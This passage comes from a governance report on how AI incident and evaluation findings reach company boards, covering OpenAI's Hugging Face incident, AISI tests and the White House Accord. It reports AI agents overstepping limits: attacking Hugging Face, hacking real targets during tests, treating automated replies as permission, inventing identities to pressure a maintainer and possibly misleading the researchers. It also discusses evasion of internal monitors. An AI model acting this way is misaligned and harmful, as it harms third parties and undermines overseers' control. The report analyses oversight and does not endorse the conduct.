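| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual activity linked to ExploitGym | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Investigators found evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

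The 27 June responders linked the activity to agents using Artifactory as a message board. But OpenAI writes that in the 5 July episode, more than a week later, the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". If those leaders did not understand what had happened, they could hardly have explained it to the company's board, so the warning could have stopped with them without anyone hiding it. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, after the first three warnings.

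Hugging Face, an outside company, also found the intrusion before OpenAI did, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to discover that its agents were probably responsible.

### What the committee did

On 21 July, in its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident with "oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It said it was also regularly briefing the committee on the strict new controls on its research systems and how much they slowed research. A week later it added that it would go through the completed review with the committee and the advisory group under the Preparedness Framework.

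So the committee was involved by the time the public heard, which is much better than learning from Twitter. OpenAI does not say in that post when it first told the committee. The date matters a lot because on 5 July directors could have asked why the tests were about to restart, but by 20 July they could only oversee the response.

In its technical report, OpenAI says that the teams handling the response reported regularly to executive leadership, and that the fixes and the investigation went through its "established safety governance processes". It describes the general roles of the advisory group and the committee. In the report, OpenAI does not say whether the committee asked for anything that managers had not proposed, or whether it used its power to halt work. The committee may not have needed to use that power, since OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from use by late July and had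 never meant to release it.

### What METR and Redwood were asked to do

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI responded well to their early criticism. When their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, the company invited them back. After a second report noted gaps, it invited them again and supplied more complete records. It gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts from a live investigation, which is unusual access, and it had little legal reason to do so. Platformer notes that the company did not have to publish this much detail, and IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* judges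 that the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state AI laws.

The terms still let OpenAI's managers control what was published. The researchers gave the company a private report with more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark the cuts, and the researchers could state at the top of the public version whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts marked in the text.

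OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. A director reading the public text would want to know which sentences had been softened.

In describing these terms, the researchers mention a private report to OpenAI but no separate copy for the committee. Their work was also meant to inform OpenAI's own report, which they did not see before publication. OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports on 26 August, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links to both. From then on, any director could compare the 91-page outside report with management's 37-page report.

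The comparison would not tell a board what it most needs to know, why the earlier warnings led to no action. The researchers' scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process and its planned fixes. The agreed period began on 26 June, so it included the first alert of that summer, but almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Directors therefore have mainly management's own account of how it missed the warnings.

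The researchers had more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They report catching errors in that analysis, expect that others remain, and say they could not rule out that the model had misled them. A short summary for directors could easily drop these caveats, which affect how much directors can rely on the findings.

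### Repairs to the channel

OpenAI has promised to change how it handles such warnings and is writing rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may decide to pause or restart a test. Under rules like these, the on-call staff of 27 June would probably not have made the decision alone. But the published outline does not say how severe a warning must be before the committee has to be told, so a serious warning could reach executives much faster and still not reach the committee.

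The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed that companies track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models involved and analyse the training data. This would partly fill the gap left in August, when outsiders could study the agents but not the company's handling of them.

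A dispute over staff has since made an independent account more valuable. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI fired safety staff involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. Whoever is right, the dismissed staff could have told the committee what the investigation found. Because management is now a party to the dispute, directors would do well to hear from the former employees directly.

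### The Medicare portal

In August 2026 OpenAI learned of another incident, involving an Australian Medicare portal, and reported it to the Australian government at least ten days later, on 10 September. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit.

Some delay is defensible, since a company needs to establish what its agents did before it alarms a government. But the dates do not show when the committee heard, which is what matters for judging how well information reaches the board. Directors who learned in August could have pressed managers to tell the Australian government sooner, whereas if they learned in September, management alone had decided when to tell it.

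### The pledge on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, ANI reported. METR and Redwood had already begun their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system by then, so the review doesn't show how OpenAI will keep that pledge. In early October, according to Reuters, OpenAI was still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish.

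The terms of the two summer projects are the best available guide. OpenAI could redact both public reports, and the published terms of neither project included a meeting with the Safety and Security Committee. Unlike the researchers who arrived on 29 July, embedded evaluators would already be there when something went wrong. Someone from METR at OpenAI in June might have seen the alert on the 27th and questioned the advice to let the test run. Whether that person could then call Kolter, or only the team that had given the advice, would depend on the contract.

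## Government AI institutes: who receives their test results

Government institutes test frontier models by agreement with the companies, much as METR does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model, but the European Commission has legal powers to evaluate one.

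### The agreements

AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. The UK government has also published broader memoranda with three companies, which touch on testing among many other subjects. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company gives AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and exchanges information with it about emerging security risks, for 36 months. The earlier *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) provides for the two sides to continue their research together. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* mentions a possible new programme for sharing technical information. All three memoranda are voluntary and not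 legally binding.

The chief executives signed for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither text specifies who inside the company receives test results, whether AISI may publish them, or whether the company may comment first. The Google DeepMind memorandum's confidentiality terms require little more than compliance with data-protection law. Both texts allow for separate binding agreements, so the parties may have settled these points in unpublished contracts.

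Google DeepMind's results would also have to pass through more management to reach the board. The party to its memorandum is Google LLC, a subsidiary of Alphabet, whose directors oversee the whole group. Even if everyone at the laboratory accepted a warning, it would have to go through Google's management to reach Alphabet's directors.

The UK's descriptions of the work are a little more informative. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, findings feed into "day-to-day engagement" with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts, and help companies make decisions about deployment. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a team of researchers who work closely with the companies to find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards. This contact between technical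 teams is a good way to fix problems in a model, but it gives directors no reason to hear about them.

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), AISI called evaluations a key tool for "decision-makers" judging whether a system's protections are sufficient, but it did not identify those decision-makers. At most companies they would be the managers who approve releases, and at OpenAI they would include the board's Safety and Security Committee. AISI also wrote that the science was too young for its tests to certify a model as safe. Because a test alone implies no approval, directors who hear from managers that the government has tested a model should ask what the government found.

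The same text gives an idea of how long directors might wait. AISI's quickest automated tests took one to two weeks, including the report. If the results were worrying, AISI moved on to slower tests, the most intensive of which could take several weeks. A worrying early result therefore delays the full results, and the company may have set its launch date by the time they arrive.

Some of AISI's work now examines the companies as well as their models. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors, similar to the attacks METR and Redwood carried out at OpenAI that summer. These monitors are part of a company's controls, so internal audit and the board's risk committee would ordinarily deal with weaknesses in them.

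CAISI made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST announced agreements with three more companies in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) and said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

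NIST writes that the agreements support information-sharing and encourage "voluntary product improvements". It says that evaluators from several agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials who specialise in AI and national security, but it doesn't name anyone on the companies' side.

### The July incident

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had set AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In a small minority of runs, agents had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took nearly all of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to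 accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes whom the institute told outside the companies. The institute told GitHub, where the agents had acted, before publishing. The two worked together to notify the users whom the agent had contacted, and AISI also got in touch with other affected parties. It published a summary and a technical report on 4 August, one week after the discovery. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gives the same publication date.

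AISI wrote that it would continue to work closely with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation, so someone at each company presumably knew before the public account appeared on 4 August. AISI does not say when it told the companies or what job the person it told held, and it does not mention either board. Once the account was public, any director could read it without waiting for managers to forward it.

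AISI's account would have been worth reading in full, because the incident could be confused with another. Anthropic had disclosed in late July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own tests, after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Poor isolation contributed to both incidents, so a manager could in good faith have presented them to directors as a single problem. But AISI had also seen a model deceive people without being prompted to, and directors could easily have missed that if the two incidents were merged into one agenda item.

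AISI also admitted that it had not revisited its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models improved, and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. Its list of posts shows an update on its security changes on 1 October and an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. The public can therefore follow AISI's response more easily than it can learn what either company's directors asked for.

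### GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before OpenAI released it on 3 September, again with the filters against hacking switched off. Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on, much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were against targets outside the scope of its task, and occasionally happened even after AISI had rewritten the instructions to state the limits explicitly. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

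AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, since the model may have noticed that its surroundings were not real and behaved differently as a result. It also noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour.

The institute's post about these tests is dated 28 September, 25 days after the launch. The security company Socket had already discussed the finding by 8 September in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, together with other test results for the model. The most likely source is OpenAI's system card, the document a company publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and risks. If so, OpenAI's managers had the finding before the launch and, to their credit, chose to disclose it.

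A system card is still management's account, and management chooses what to emphasise. OpenAI's launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), described Astra as a significant step up in cyber capability and as less likely overall than its predecessor to break restrictions. Socket supports the second claim with figures from a large simulation, in which Astra produced fewer than half as many serious warnings as Sol. AISI found the reverse for one dangerous kind of behaviour. Both results can be right, because a model may behave better on average but worse when it has a hard target and a way to attack it. A director who remembered only the overall comparison would miss AISI's less reassuring result.

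OpenAI also revised the card after the launch. According to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 9 September it expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should also weigh the remaining failures and the limits of monitoring. Directors who relied on the 3 September card when they considered the launch would not have seen this fuller warning unless somebody gave it to them separately.

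On 1 December, AISI published results showing that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the British Prime Minister had the findings before he made a statement on AI on 30 November. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for two weeks. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that it had released the model with stricter safeguards. The public does not know whether OpenAI's safety committee received the findings before the launch.

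### The American order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days.

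Under the order's text, the 30-day period comes before the company shares the model with other "trusted partners", who may get it earlier than the public. Press reports usually describe it as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump put off signing a version in May because he feared it would make the US lose its lead over China.

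The order's only provision on who receives an assessment is that officials share it with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". Access to the models is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which seem intended mainly to protect the companies' secrets while the government has the models. EY expects officials to use the period to raise concerns confidentially with the developer. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a director could not use it to demand a copy of an assessment.

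Officials reviewed a draft of the framework with companies in Washington on 4 August, and the administration decided not to publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those present, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, who could not establish that day whether the text was final. Two days later Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to it. Her account, drawn partly from a source and partly from other press reports, gives the main terms:

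- The framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk. Her source said that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".
- Companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- Submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed records of access, and employees' access to them is limited. Nolan takes this to mean the company's own staff.

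Testing a nearly finished model makes the result more accurate, but directors would then hear of a serious problem only when the company is ready to sell. Preventing staff from freely using the model during the review could help directors. The company would have less to lose by waiting for the result, and directors would have a better chance of intervening before the model does any work inside the company.

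Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations wrote to Trump to ask for the text. The first signatory was Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), and the others ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but wanted it to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that a text known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed it to legislate.

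The letter does not mention directors, but publication would help them too. They could check what managers had agreed to and whether the terms restrict who in the company may see a result. Until then, directors depend on managers to tell them both the terms and the findings.

### Must a director see a government result?

No published term requires the institutes' test results to reach a company's directors. The UK memoranda with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, NIST's announcement and the June order do not mention directors. The unpublished contracts and the framework may differ, though nobody has reported that they do.

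In the US, classification could make the problem worse. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read classified information, whatever their seniority in a company. An engineer with a clearance might learn how far a model had passed the NSA's threshold, but could not lawfully tell the chair of the board's safety committee if the chair had no clearance. Managers usually filter findings by judging what directors need, but here the law would stop even a manager who wanted to pass the finding on.

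Ordinary confidentiality is a weaker obstacle. A company's directors normally count as part of the company, so a confidentiality agreement need not keep a result from them unless it restricts access to named staff. Bank examination reports are confidential too, and examiners expect the bank's directors to read them. The greater danger is that a cautious manager or lawyer treats "confidential" as a reason to limit who sees the result.

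A board deciding on a launch needs to know that the government was worried, how worried it was, and whether the company has dealt with the cause. It rarely needs a description of how a model broke into a network, which could help an attacker. That risk is a reasonable ground for limiting who receives the test results, as is the fact that directors often have other jobs, advisers and investments.

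A company could arrange for at least one member of its safety committee to hold a security clearance. OpenAI has an obvious candidate in Paul Nakasone, a committee member who used to run the NSA. A cleared director could read the full result and question the officials who produced it, but could not explain the details to uncleared colleagues, who would have to vote largely on trust. A second cleared director would help, since the two could debate the result with each other.

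The other directors could work from an unclassified summary giving the general kind of danger, the government's level of concern and any fixes it thought necessary. Ideally, the testing agency would write this summary. If managers write it, they again choose what the board sees, and the directors have no original to check it against. Agencies may be reluctant to write it, and even a statement that a model passed the threshold might be classified, so it would help a company to settle these questions before it submits a model.

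Unclassified results are much easier to pass to a board. The board can instruct its staff to copy every government report to the safety committee on the day it arrives, and invite the testers to a private session. The UK memoranda with Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not prevent either step. The institutes may hesitate to suggest these steps because their access depends on the goodwill of the managers whose work they would be discussing.

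Directors also have a strong commercial reason to ask about government test results. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on security before they became available again. A board that had not already seen the government's concerns would have learned of them when the models became unavailable.

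## The White House Accord and its promise of a board committee

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of every kind, and Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to start using it. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI.

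Each company promised to have a committee of independent directors that receives reports from outside auditors and evaluators. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a rule that broad, although Anthropic's policy, as described secondhand, gives directors the feedback on its risk reports.

### The four layers

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

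1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team. It makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
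3. An independent external auditor or evaluator. It assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board. It oversees the people in the other three layers, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes what they identify.

This is close to the three lines model, but the signatories did not say whether the internal team reports to management or to the board, as internal audit would. The clause on the board committee mentions "internal and external auditors", which suggests internal audit, but a company could comply with either reporting line.

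The outside auditor's job is narrower than it might seem, because a control can work as intended and still be too weak. OpenAI's monitoring tool, for example, raised an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. An auditor who looked only at the tool might have passed it, while one who counted the staff's response as part of the controls would probably have reported a serious finding to the directors. The accord allows either approach, and the company will usually settle which one applies when it agrees on the auditor's scope.

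### What "receive reports" leaves open

The committee is "to oversee and receive reports from" both the teams that operate the controls and the internal and external auditors and evaluators. On a generous reading, evaluators would report directly to the committee, and a manager's summary of their work would not count. The committee's oversight could include choosing the auditor, setting its scope and hearing its complaints about access. Zuckerberg seems to have understood it in roughly this way. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), in its account of his remarks at the White House, reports that boards would independently review auditors' reports.

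A company could also comply with much less. It could have the auditor write a long report for the safety team and a two-page version for directors, which would still be a report from the auditor. Managers could comment on the draft, as OpenAI's did on METR and Redwood's, or remove passages before it went to the committee. The signatories did not set a minimum number of reports or promise that the committee would get the full text, receive it before a launch, or meet the evaluator without managers in the room.

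The duty to ensure that problems are fixed is the strongest part of the clause, because it makes directors responsible for the outcome. But a committee can only follow up on problems it has heard about. It may also have to take the internal team's word that a fix works, since the accord doesn't ask the outside auditor to check again. The accord also doesn't give the committee power to hold back a model. OpenAI's safety committee has that power, but a committee at another company would have whatever powers its board chose to give it.

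The accord also gives an evaluator no recourse if the committee ignores a finding. The government has since opened one reporting channel, but only for the companies. On 4 October Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force, and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it has told AI labs to report incidents. Many findings are not incidents, such as a hole in a monitoring system that no agent has yet used, which is the kind of problem directors would most want to hear about early.

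### The timetable

The four commitments initially had no deadlines. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House then announced some deadlines. The table is based on CNA's (2026) account of the White House statement.

| Deadline | Step | The White House's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | The companies "agreed" |
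| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The signatories "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | The companies "will aim to" |

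So the softest wording applies to the board committee, perhaps for an innocent reason. The people who signed the accord were executives, who can hire an auditor themselves, but only a board can set up one of its committees. Several of the signatories sit on their companies' boards, but none could bind the other directors. Still, a company whose committee had not met by 31 January could say that it had aimed to.

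The first meeting also has a modest purpose. A committee can review compliance with the accord by going through a checklist, which management can prepare, to confirm that the team exists, the company has hired the auditor and the standards are in place. The committee could do this without reading any findings. Some companies may not have any by then, because an auditor hired at the end of December would have had a month to get access, do the work and write it up.

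The order of the deadlines makes this worse. The companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls, so the auditors may at first have nothing to judge the controls against. An auditor could usefully spend the month commenting on the draft standards, but it might then have to assess rules it had helped to write.

It is also unclear whether using an evaluator like METR would meet the December deadline. The September text allows an "auditor or evaluator", and METR's team at Anthropic could reasonably count as an evaluator. The December statement mentions only hiring an external auditor, and METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. Anthropic could rely on METR, hire an audit firm, or do both, in which case the committee would receive two quite different kinds of report.

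### The boards of Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX

Anthropic and OpenAI already have safety committees that they could designate under the accord. The White House's December statement, as CNA reports it, names no committee or members for the other four signatories. The word "designate" allows a company to create a new committee or give the job to an existing one. Listed companies in the US must have an audit committee of independent directors, so Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia could each use theirs. Audit committee members would be used to questioning outside auditors and meeting them privately. But they would also be busy with the accounts, and few are likely to have the background to judge a test of whether a model deceives its overseers. A new committee could recruit people with that background, but it would take longer to set up.

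SpaceX's directors, like Alphabet's, would be somewhat removed from work on the models. Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*, and SpaceX attended the December meeting. If SpaceX's board appoints the committee, the directors who hear about xAI's models will also oversee its rockets and satellites. Nvidia releases models too, but it makes most of its money from selling chips to companies that train models, including the other signatories, so its committee would see little of the risk that its customers create.

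Independence also means less at a company with a controlling shareholder. Under stock exchange rules, a director can count as independent even if a dominant owner put them on the board, so long as they have no material relationship with the company. Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and holds a majority of its votes. A committee that wanted to hold back a model against his wishes would be opposing the person who decides whether its members keep their seats. Musk controls SpaceX. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, together hold most of the votes at Alphabet, though neither is its chief executive. Nvidia has no controlling shareholder, so its independent directors risk less by opposing Huang.

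A committee can still be useful at a controlled company. Its members owe legal duties to the company, not only to the person who chose them. A listed company must disclose that a director has resigned over a disagreement about how it is run, and a resignation over an ignored safety finding would be embarrassing. The controlling shareholder may also want the finding, since he has the most to lose from a disaster and his own managers may be filtering what he hears. But directors need the evaluator's own words to have this kind of influence, because it is much harder to resign over a summary that lists the problem as "in progress".

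### Who counts as an independent auditor

The most common complaint about the accord is that anyone can be the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

Desai describes two ways this could go wrong. The assessor may have helped design the controls it is judging. Or the developer and assessor may agree on a narrow scope, so that a favourable report leaves out the major risks and readers, possibly including directors, mistake it for an endorsement of the whole system. The accord would not stop Anthropic, for example, from hiring its business partner Accenture as its independent auditor. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, and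 to state the scope, limits and material findings of their work clearly enough for boards to know how far to trust it.

Desai recommends accreditation where it is appropriate, and she has an interest in doing so because the firm she runs, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm in the business, is open about the industry's interest. Its summary argues that a credible market would protect the public and stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Strict rules on qualifications would bring work to firms like these, and might shut out a non-profit that knows far more about frontier models but has no accreditation. Desai concedes that experts in model behaviour and experts in controls are both necessary, and that neither can automatically assess everything.

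Kumari, who has nothing to sell, describes the same gap in *US AI accord*, a newspaper explainer, noting that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Good audits are also scarce, whoever is allowed to do them, because the more demanding kinds that Brundage and colleagues describe are not yet feasible. Desai's own example of progress is a joint product from the accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC, which combines a standard examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. That is a sensible purchase for a business selling an AI agent, but it is some way from testing whether a frontier developer could detect its own models working against it.

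### The case for a voluntary promise

The accord's defenders see the freedom to choose an auditor as a strength. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that companies can pick a technically able auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and can change their methods as the models change. It also argues that outside checks of a company's processes may catch flaws before they do any harm, and that if something does go wrong, courts will find it easier to tell recklessness from an honest blind spot. This last argument applies to directors too, because a committee that has read the auditor's report and acted on it is in a much better position afterwards than one that never asked for a report.

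Zuckerberg defended the accord more modestly, calling it "a start" that the whole industry could agree to. Broad agreement has some value, since the signatories disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and a stricter text might have had fewer signatures. But the industry has made voluntary promises before. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that President Biden brokered voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023.

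One objection to the accord is that nobody can enforce it. The text says only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time", and Trump praised the companies for their "self-policing". Cato replies that a public promise has legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company that breaks one. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities early in 2027.

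The loose wording of the board clause weakens the FTC enforcement that Cato is counting on. The FTC could probably act against a company that claimed to have hired an independent auditor and had not. It would find it much harder to act against a company whose committee received one thin report a year, because that company would have done what it said. A promise to send the committee every auditor's full report within a week would be just as voluntary but much easier to enforce.

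Prosecutors may also supply some pressure. On the day of the December meeting, the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. STL.News, which had not seen the full memorandum, reported in *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) that the announcement emphasised independent testing and continuous monitoring. The guidance creates no new crime, but if a company is already under investigation, a record of outside tests that went to the board and led to repairs could help it.

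The companies could close many of these gaps themselves, because they also agreed to meet regularly and set standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow the pace of AI development. The companies' lawyers may well advise them to keep the agenda short, but a common rule on how an auditor's report reaches directors should be one of the safer items, since it would not affect prices or release dates.

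## What AI laws say about directors and outside findings

The White House accord has no penalties of its own. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and those laws do carry penalties. Only Illinois requires companies to hire an outside auditor every year. None of the four laws requires a company to give an outsider's findings to its directors.

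### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models most strictly when they pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations does. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as a malicious user would. They must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's department for these rules. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

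The Act lets a company do the testing itself and gives directors no role in it. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws, under which developers mostly assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them.

The Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, is more demanding. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

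The safety chapter requires testing by qualified independent evaluators as well as by the company's own staff. A company can do without the independent evaluators if its model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company sends the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model's risks and safeguards and includes any available reports from outside evaluators, within the limits of confidentiality. It normally files the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If no outsider tested the model, the company has to explain why.

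The Code also expects the company to assign oversight of systemic risk to a committee of the "management body in its supervisory function", which at an American company would be the board of directors, or to another suitable independent body. It expects somebody such as the head of internal audit to provide assurance. The company must give these people adequate resources, including access to information. This arrangement closely resembles the three lines model.

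But no measure in the Code calls for sending the evaluators' reports to the committee. Directors who asked for a report would probably be right to cite the rule on access to information, but they would have to know about the report first.

The AI Office can act on what it receives. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and ultimately have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and directors would certainly hear about such a fine.

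### Illinois

The three state laws put their main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that the law's annual audit has no equivalent in California or New York. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included a similar audit, but the governor vetoed the bill.

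The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer, from January 2028, to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The auditor checks compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, chiefly that the developer publishes and follows a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor does not have to test a model. A developer that set itself weak thresholds and stayed within them could get a clean report.

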